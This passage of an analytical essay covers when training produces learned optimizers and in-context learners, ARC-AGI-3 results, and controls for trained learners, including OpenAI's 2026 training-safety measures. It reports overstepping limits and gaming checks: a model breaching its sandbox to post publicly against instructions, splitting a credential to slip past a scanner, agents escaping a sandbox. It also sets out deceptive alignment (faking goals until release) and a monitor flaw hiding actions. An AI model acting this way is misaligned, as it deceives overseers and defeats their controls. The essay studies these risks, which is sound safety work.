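| Tasks (N) | Best x | Bits per task at the best x | Bits per task with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With two tasks, a network that optimizes by itself has almost no advantage over one that relies on tuning, but with 100 tasks it has ten times as many bits available.

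The result depends heavily on the assumption that every task needs its own policy. N is the number of different policies. In CoinRun, going right and avoiding obstacles worked in every training level, so N was far smaller than the number of levels. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, since an environment can vary a lot in its details but very little in its overall structure.

They also assume that f hardly depends on N, because a general search procedure is much the same whatever task it is used for. If f instead grew in proportion to N, as in f(x) = Nx², the best x would be 0.5 whether there were 2 tasks or 200, so adding tasks would no longer favour learned optimization.

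The smooth rise in the table comes from my choice of f. In a real system, the number of bits needed might not start at zero, because half a search algorithm may be useless. Adding a fixed 60 bits for any x above 0 makes x = 0 the best choice up to 15 tasks. At 16 tasks, the best x jumps to about 6.3. So the model can predict either a gradual or a sudden change.

The formula doesn't require the network to search through plans. A network that works out which bandit it faces also narrows down its options, so the model is at least as much an argument for in-context learning as for mesa-optimizers.

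### The other conditions from 2019

Hubinger and colleagues expect compression to favor mesa-optimizers even where tasks vary little. A list of every turn through one long maze takes more space than a general procedure for finding paths. An outer loop biased toward simple networks might therefore produce a general maze solver after training on a single maze.

The outer loop must also be able to reach such a network, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it may never find a good search procedure if all the half-finished versions perform badly.

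Memory should make learned optimization more likely, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a long computation. Penalizing computing time should make it less likely, because a network that has to answer quickly does better with rules of thumb learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative.

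They also suggest that a system trained to predict people may need some machinery for reasoning about optimization, because people often optimize, and that the system could then reuse this machinery for its own choices. This condition would apply to any model trained on human writing. It is the hardest to test, because nobody can easily remove the human reasoning from text and keep everything else.

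### When networks stop memorizing

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of variety by changing the number of training tasks. They made each task from the same set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. A transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image. Its weights stayed fixed during testing.

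When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorized them all. It labelled the first image in a series as accurately as the last, so the examples did not improve its accuracy. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize which training task it was in, but this did not help on new tasks. It improved with examples on unseen tasks only when trained on at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks.

The procedure it had learned was general but not very powerful. It also worked on pictures of clothing. After 99 examples, it labelled 62% of new ones correctly, compared with 51% for a network that learned from the same examples by gradient descent. On color photographs of objects, it labelled only 19% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

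Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a threshold in a setting where they could calculate what an ideal memorizer and an ideal learner would do (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). In each task, the transformer used up to 16 noisy examples to predict a number that depended on eight hidden weights. The training tasks came from a fixed set.

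A version with one hidden weight shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks are y = x and y = 3x, and a new task is y = 5x. After the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), the ideal memorizer concludes that this must be the task y = 3x and predicts 12 for x = 4. The ideal learner is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples but pulls its slope slightly towards zero to allow for noise. With the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used, the slope is

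(1 × 5 + 2 × 10) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 4.76,

so it predicts about 19. The right answer is 20.

The transformers behaved like the memorizer when trained on up to about 64 tasks. The effect of adding more data from the same tasks reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below this threshold, more data made the transformers more like the memorizer, while above it, more data made them more like ridge regression, which also works on new tasks.

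This is some of the best evidence that learning can arise without anyone asking for it, because the memorizer still had the lower training loss above the threshold. By Ortega and colleagues' argument, a network that fully minimized its loss would treat the training tasks as the only possible ones. These networks fell short of that minimum and became more general than their outer objective required. Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not explain the result, because the networks also outperformed a memorizer that Raventós and colleagues had blurred by the best possible amount.

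Still, all the tasks in the experiment shared one simple structure, and Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. The threshold grew slowly, roughly doubling each time the number of hidden weights doubled, even though the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. This is encouraging for people who expect learning to emerge in richer settings.

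### Simplicity, size and getting stuck

The same experiments give qualified support to the argument about compression. Weight decay, which favors simpler networks, lowered the number of tasks needed for general learning, but it also made the networks less accurate.

Network size had mixed effects. Hubinger and colleagues expected that training could find more algorithms in a larger network, but that a smaller one would face more pressure to compress. Raventós and colleagues found that a small transformer stopped memorizing at between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, far fewer than the larger one needed. Kirsch and colleagues found that generalization required a large enough network. Enlarging a model without making its training more varied could therefore make it a better memorizer. This is consistent with the AdA results, in which bigger models gained more from a larger task pool.

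The outer loop had trouble finding a general learner in one of Kirsch and colleagues' experiments. The loss hardly moved for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. This plateau got longer as the number of tasks increased. Within their limit of 50,000 steps, a network could have too few tasks to stop memorizing or too many to get off the plateau. The 2019 formula has no upper limit on the number of tasks, because it assumes that the outer loop can find the best network.

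Kirsch and colleagues shortened the plateau by using larger training batches. They eliminated it by shuffling the labels in one fixed way for a fraction of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize first. They suspect that natural data, including language, contains many easy patterns of this kind. If so, ordinary text may already provide the kind of curriculum that researchers have had to design in other settings.

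The amount of memory a network could use predicted its learning ability better than its number of parameters did. An LSTM trained on the scrambled digits reached only 28% on the clothing images. A classifier that received one image at a time could only memorize tasks, however many it trained on, because its input contained no examples to learn from.

### Learning that fades with more training

A network that has become an in-context learner may not remain one. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes networks that could label an item either by using an example in their input or by remembering the item's class in their weights. Earlier researchers had stopped training after 500,000 steps, while the ability to use examples was still improving. With much longer training, that ability peaked and then disappeared as memory in the weights gradually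 replaced it, while the training loss kept falling throughout. The ability disappeared even when the input always contained an example that was sufficient for the right answer.

Raventós and colleagues saw something similar below their threshold. Networks first moved towards ridge regression and then turned back towards memorizing. The number of training steps before they turned back grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power of 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled it. Above the threshold, the networks kept approaching ridge regression even when training lasted four times as long.

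Variety may therefore determine both whether the ability appears and whether it lasts, although the two experiments used different tasks. A developer's test results for one saved version of a model may therefore not hold for a version trained further on the same data. The model could gain or lose the ability, and the training loss would not reveal the change.

### What deliberate programmes supplied by hand

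RL² grouped episodes into trials, kept the network's memory between episodes and gave the network the reward as an input. AdA also needed a curriculum and a teacher. Learned optimization that nobody asked for would be unlikely if it needed all of this too.

A language model gets some of these ingredients without anyone planning it. Its context acts as a memory, and each document resembles a new task because its earlier parts help predict its later parts. Raventós and colleagues cite experiments by Chan and colleagues where in-context learning required training data with items that recur in bursts and many classes that are rare overall. Text has both features, but Raventós and colleagues note that very little of it consists of neatly formatted series of examples.

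We also can't reliably estimate the cost of an accidental learner from the cost of deliberate projects such as VeLO and Celo2, because an in-context learner can arise as a by-product of training that a developer would have paid for anyway.

Training on text alone is less likely to teach a model to use several attempts at an interactive task than to continue a list of examples. Before LaMer's training, the model hardly improved when it could retry MineSweeper, and standard reinforcement learning did little to encourage exploration. If a model became good at exploring unfamiliar environments without being trained to, that would therefore be stronger evidence of unplanned learning than skill at continuing lists.

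### General models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this skill with small turn-based games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a set of allowed actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number taken by first-time human players. A score of 100% means the player finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

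When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best verified score of a frontier model was about 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-6 Astra got that score with ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.

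Scores have continued to rise. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports December results of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon on the same harness. These figures come from a news report. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release about one of the competition's winners, confirms the date of the results but not these models' scores.

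The gains show that general models can now work out the rules and goals of games they have not played, with little experience of each. With another harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This behavior looks much more like AdA's inner loop than like recognizing a familiar task. However, ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic with fixed goals, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

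### How memory and thinking time affect the scores

The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At Astra's maximum reasoning effort, it raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Some observers consider the higher score less meaningful, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that it depended on proprietary software. That criticism is fair for comparisons between companies, but it does not affect the rise on the Standard harness.

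OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for such features in July. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's measurements of Astra show a similarly large effect. A low score in a test of this kind may therefore mean only that the model could not retain what it had worked out.

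Memory also affected how much extra reasoning helped. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, although it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Astra may have spent much of the extra reasoning on the Standard harness reconstructing what it had forgotten.

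This result fits Hubinger and colleagues' claim that memory makes limits on computing time less restrictive. But these runs test only how well a finished model performs, while the claim was about which models training produces.

### What nobody outside the companies knows about the training

How much ARC-AGI-3 matters for unplanned learning depends on how the models were trained, and little about their training is public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description that fits almost any current model. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not discuss its training.

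If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of generated puzzle games with hidden rules, its success would mainly extend AdA's result to a much larger model already trained on language. If its training contained no interactive games, the same score would be strong evidence that a broad mixture of other tasks is enough to produce this ability. ARC Prize tests models on games outside its public set, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the solutions, but it could still have trained on similar games.

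Frontier training may well fall between these cases, with reinforcement learning on software, web browsing and other long tasks that reward exploration. Developers want agents that can adapt, so "when nobody asks for it" describes this training less and less well. But developers may ask for adaptation without asking for a model that searches internally or has its own objective.

### Planning in notes and in code

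Astra's notes contain explicit plans. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to parts of the game. Notes like this record the plan Astra chose, but not how many alternatives it considered.

The search is easier to see in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. ARC Prize observed Astra building search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and compared the programs' predictions with what happened. These programs compare options against a goal, but ARC Prize does not report how much the harness encouraged Astra to write them.

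Zeng and colleagues deliberately produced similar behaviour with a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past observations and use it to plan. They report scores of 95% to 99% on the public games without changing any weights. However, ARC Prize has not verified these results, and they ran some games twice and kept the better score.

The 2019 definition doesn't make clear whether a network that writes a search program is a mesa-optimizer. The combined system searches for plans that score well, but the network itself may have learned only when such a program is useful and how to write one. The goal in this case is to win a game, and people can read that goal in the program. A search inside the network's activations might have a different goal, and people might not be able to read it.

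### Expected, exceptional or badly defined

There is now a strong case for expecting scale and variety to produce learned optimization in the form of in-context learning. Networks adopted general methods even where memorizing would have lowered their training loss, and large models now learn new games within a run. The 2019 formula predicted the direction of this change, but not the plateaus or the later fading.

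That conclusion is harder to extend to mesa-optimizers, because ridge regression does not compare plans or represent a preferred outcome in the world. The clearest circuit evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a game in which players do badly if they don't look ahead, and even there researchers found no separate goal. People who regard mesa-optimization as a computationally demanding special case can also argue that an outer loop with plenty of computing power can find good rules of thumb in advance. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument about the models of 2019, which used far more computation in training than in each use. This argument is weaker for models that reason at length before each move.

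Alternatively, the question may have no single answer because learning, search and rules of thumb blend into one another. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition. Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer trained on 2¹⁰ tasks did better on new tasks than the ideal memorizer but worse than ridge regression, so either label would be partly wrong. But the boundary became sharper as the data per task grew, and they expect a true jump in the limit, so the categories may be real even though they blur in a small experiment.

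Researchers should now expect in-context learning by default in a large model trained on varied data. Models trained on long interactive tasks also seem likely to do some planning. No experiment so far supports a confident estimate, high or low, of how likely a network is to rank its options by an objective it acquired by accident.

A developer could narrow the uncertainty about games by training two copies of a model, one with interactive environments in its reinforcement learning and one without, and testing both on ARC-AGI-3. As a partial substitute, outsiders can study the competition's winning systems, which are open source according to Faisal. The best of them scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and researchers can remove its memory or its planning code and see how far the score falls.

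## Keeping a trained learner under control

Developers usually cannot tell whether a trained learner has an objective of its own, so they need controls that work either way. Most of these controls limit something that helps the system learn, such as varied tasks or memory, so they make it somewhat less capable.

### Choosing what the learner practises

Developers could keep a learner from acquiring a dangerous skill by leaving tasks that require it out of training. For example, AdA never learned to use one object to move another because its training environment, XLand, almost never required it.

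Leaving a skill out of training works best on narrow learners. Raventós and colleagues' transformers solved new tasks once they had trained on enough different ones, and an agent that explores well might learn a missing skill while working. Developers therefore have to write tests for the excluded skill, even though they never train on them, to find out whether the system has learned it anyway.

Developers can also restrict the environment in which a model is trained. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most capable models without live internet access, in virtual machines on clusters cut off from outside networks. Teams of the company's strongest models then try to break out of this setup.

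Removing tasks can conflict with another control, generating tasks that expose wrong goals. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, regret-based training corrected some wrong goals, but only if the generator could place the cheese away from the corner, and it took up to twice the training time. A wrong goal that remains after training will show up only in tests that vary something the generator held fixed. Those tests are more likely to reveal it if people other than the generator's designers write them.

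### Restricting what the outer loop can learn

Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, which adds what Moudgil and colleagues call an extra tunable knob. This setting firmly limits how fast the learned network can change the weights. With a learning rate of 0.001, the typical change to a weight is 0.001 per step before weight decay, whatever the network outputs. But 10,000 such steps in the same direction would add up to a change of 10, so the limit gives a user time to notice a bad update rule without preventing the damage.

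*Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) describes a stricter design, Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). LPO learns a drift function, a penalty that discourages an agent from changing its policy too much at once. Mirror Learning theory guarantees that training converges if the drift function meets certain conditions, including that an unchanged policy receives no penalty.

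LPO's structure enforces the conditions. The ratio p is an action's new probability divided by its old probability. The network has no bias terms (constants added to its calculations), and every input is multiplied by either 1 − p or log p. If the policy has not changed, p is 1, so every input is 0 and the network outputs 0. If an action's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, p is 1.5 and the two factors are −0.5 and about 0.41, so the outer loop can choose the penalty.

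The guarantee doesn't cover which goal an agent learns. An agent trained with LPO on CoinRun could still learn to run right and ignore the coin. LPO also could not have produced DiscoRL's unusual predictions, because it learns only the penalty. Real training only approximates the updates the theory assumes. If an agent's return kept falling, its developers would know the guarantee had not held in practice.

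### Reading a learned rule

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) introduced LPO and then turned the learned rule into a form people can read. LPO's drift network depended on only two quantities, the probability ratio and the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. The designers left out information about the task and the progress of training, partly because more inputs would have made the function harder to analyse.

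The learned function has only two inputs, so a researcher can map all of it by testing 100 values of each, or 10,000 points in total. With ten inputs, the same grid would need 10²⁰ points. The designers also started the network close to the penalty in PPO, a common hand-written algorithm, so they could see what the outer loop had changed. They then wrote a short formula based on the learned function.

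People can check such a formula line by line, but it may omit something the network does. Developers can detect this by training some agents with the formula and others with the network, then comparing the results. The method suits small rules. It is harder to apply to VeLO, whose recurrent network produces output that depends on the whole run so far, and it doesn't work for an in-context learner, which has no separate rule to extract.

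### Memory and deceptive alignment

Wiping a learner's memory between tasks stops it from accumulating knowledge, including knowledge about its overseers. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to care about this in their account of deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training only to protect a different objective. They list three conditions:

1. The system has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
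2. It can model the fact that training selects it for an outer objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, for instance when training ends.

Suppose an agent wants red objects, but its makers reward it for reaching doors. If it pursues red objects in training, it collects 10 before the outer loop changes its goal. If it goes to the doors instead, it collects none during training but may keep its goal and collect 1,000 after release. Pretending to want doors is worthwhile if the agent thinks it has more than a 1% chance of being released with its goal unchanged. An agent would take the 10 at once if it cared only about the current episode, did not know that its behaviour affects its weights, or expected the corrections never to stop.

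Memory matters most for the second condition. Hubinger and colleagues write that a system with memory across episodes could model the outer objective faster than training corrects the system's own objective. An RL² network already kept its memory between episodes within a maze, and its weights changed only after a batch of trials. However, its memory was wiped between mazes, which limited what it could accumulate, and none of the experiments suggests that a network of that size models its own training. A large language model may have learned about AI training from text before its first task, and wiping its working memory would not remove that knowledge.

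Giving an agent less memory can greatly reduce its performance. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 without its earlier reasoning. Developers can check that a memory reset works by running the same task after several different earlier tasks and comparing the agent's behaviour. An agent that can write files could leave itself notes, so the reset has to remove those too.

Forgetting can also make an agent less safe. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails after its software condensed a long context and dropped an instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When OpenAI trained a model to remember them, it stayed aligned for longer.

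This evidence is an incident and a company's account of its own model, and neither compares the same agent with and without lasting memory. Still, they suggest keeping important restrictions outside the agent's memory. For example, software that blocks the deletion of an email until the user confirms will keep blocking it even when the reason is no longer in the agent's memory.

### Shortening the horizon

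An outer loop that scores only immediate results gives a system less reason to develop the long-term objective that Hubinger and colleagues' first condition requires. But it also removes the reason to explore. An agent trained this way on Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit would gain nothing by giving up reward on one pull for information that helps only on later pulls.

The control can fail if a second outer loop selects among the agents. This happened in Krueger and colleagues' tests with population-based training, although context swapping largely prevented it. The warning sign is an agent that gives up immediate reward and benefits later.

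Developers have to check both how often the outer loop acts and what the score counts. Celo2's outer loop adjusts the rule every 50 steps, in runs of up to 2,000 steps, but its method also accounts for effects beyond those 50 steps, so its horizon is longer than the interval between updates.

A less extreme change is to score the whole training run instead of only its end. VeLO's outer loop scored the final loss, and the size of the weights in the networks it trained changed in an unusual way during training. When Celo2's outer loop scored the average loss instead, the weights behaved much as they do with AdamW, and the final results were still good. Celo2's normalized updates probably account for much of the difference, so this comparison is only weak evidence for scoring the whole run.

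### Why learners are hard to test

A fixed policy without memory responds to a given observation the same way every time, apart from any deliberate randomness. A learner's response also depends on its history. Each pull of a two-armed bandit has four possible results, because either arm can succeed or fail, so 20 pulls can produce about 1.1 trillion different histories.

Testers can still sample these histories if the weights are frozen and every run starts with an empty memory. But if the agent keeps its memory or changes its weights after release, each copy starts its next task from a state that nobody has tested, and the original test result, though correct, applies only to the starting state.

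Sheth and colleagues describe this as a failure of certification over time. A product passes if its estimated risk is below a threshold ε, and certification fails if a later product's estimated risk is above it. With a threshold of 1%, for example, today's product might have an estimated risk of 0.2% and next month's a risk of 3%. Both estimates use what the observer knows today, so the condition covers risks the observer can already foresee. It doesn't cover the harder case, where today's estimate for next month's product is also below 1% but is wrong.

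Long runs can cause some of the same trouble even without any reported change to the weights. OpenAI gave a few employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and made the public submission. In another case, it split a credential into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognize it.

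Checking actions one at a time can miss such behaviour, because each step may look acceptable. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. In replays of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, so it interrupted users unnecessarily.

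### Control against creativity

Open-ended search makes control harder, because its value lies in finding things its designers did not expect. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) asks whether people can control this creativity both productively and predictably.

One of Sheth and colleagues' proposals is to keep the search within a distance ε of behaviour already known to be safe. In a POET-like system, for example, this could mean that a new course may have a gap at most 0.4 wider than in an approved course. If every approved course becomes a new reference, ten steps can widen the gap by 4, although no reviewer has approved a change larger than 0.4. If only the original courses serve as references, the gap can never grow by more than 0.4 and the search soon runs out of new courses. Limiting how much each product may differ from the last allows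 the same cumulative drift as the first option. Developers would notice the drift by comparing new products with the originals.

People can also decide which products the next round builds on. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 rounds in about two weeks, and a small team could review roughly six a day. FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to evolve programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing bins. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take one person almost two years of nonstop work.

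Sheth and colleagues suggest screening everything with monitors that use few resources and passing suspicious cases to reviewers that use more. They also suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system. But these overseers are themselves changing learners, so testing one version does not cover later ones.

They argue more generally that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. This seems too strong, because a better monitor could make a system safer at the same speed and novelty. The trade-off is unavoidable only once developers have made all such improvements. Their example is OpenClaw, which passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. This is consistent with the claimed trade-off, but ordinary carelessness would also explain it.

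### The case against slowing down

Sheth and colleagues also respond to people who doubt that open-ended work needs such caution. Some expect cooperation to emerge by itself among many agents, but Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last elsewhere. Others value open-ended methods as a source of varied attacks for testing ordinary models. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say safety analysis is still needed. Others think that strict controls would fail and delay useful science.

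They tell the third group that they do not want broad constraints on development. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the risks must be addressed "before further development". Their evidence better supports demanding tight limits only where a failure would be severe or irreversible.

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests could anticipate every behaviour, and limited use of its model revealed problems that its tests had missed. This is a good argument for running small, monitored trials rather than waiting, but even small trials can have lasting effects. OpenAI's model made an unauthorized submission on GitHub, and although the company closed it quickly, other participants had already seen it and built on it.

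### Safety cases for training runs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) extended the idea to training. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

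It makes sense to apply the idea to training because an agent can do harm before anyone releases it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also warns that risks now emerge during development.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include the following:

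- Developers review the training data and penalize attempts to exploit the tests.
- Automated graders cannot see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to evade monitors that read the reasoning.
- Developers track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can rewrite.
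- Serious alerts reach a person on call and automatically pause the run.

They cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi adds that the list provides for written dissents, approval by senior leaders and the ability to roll a model back. He considers it far better than current practice but insufficient for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A blocked attempt may be the only visible sign that a learner has a wrong goal.

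### What has followed

OpenAI had stopped training runs before it published the guidelines. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and on 28 August it restarted the large run it had held back, under new requirements. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

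By November, OpenAI said it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to release. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that a model has to pass before employees can use it.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay is in noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

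OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring. The first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the designers knew about the attack when they built the monitoring, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

The outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

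Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate that the controls add 20% more computation to the model activity being monitored and significantly delay research. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow down releases.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed any attempts, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The last question matters most for deceptive alignment, because a system waiting for oversight to end would make no attempts yet. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they give the assessors less than the employee-level access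 OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

OpenAI's latest proposal would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. It would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

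A limit based on perplexity would also miss much of what makes a learner capable. The extra memory that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score did not change its weights, so its perplexity on ordinary text would have been the same without that memory. A limit meant to cover learners would need to measure how much a model can do after it has had time to adapt, with the best memory and tools its users are likely to give it.
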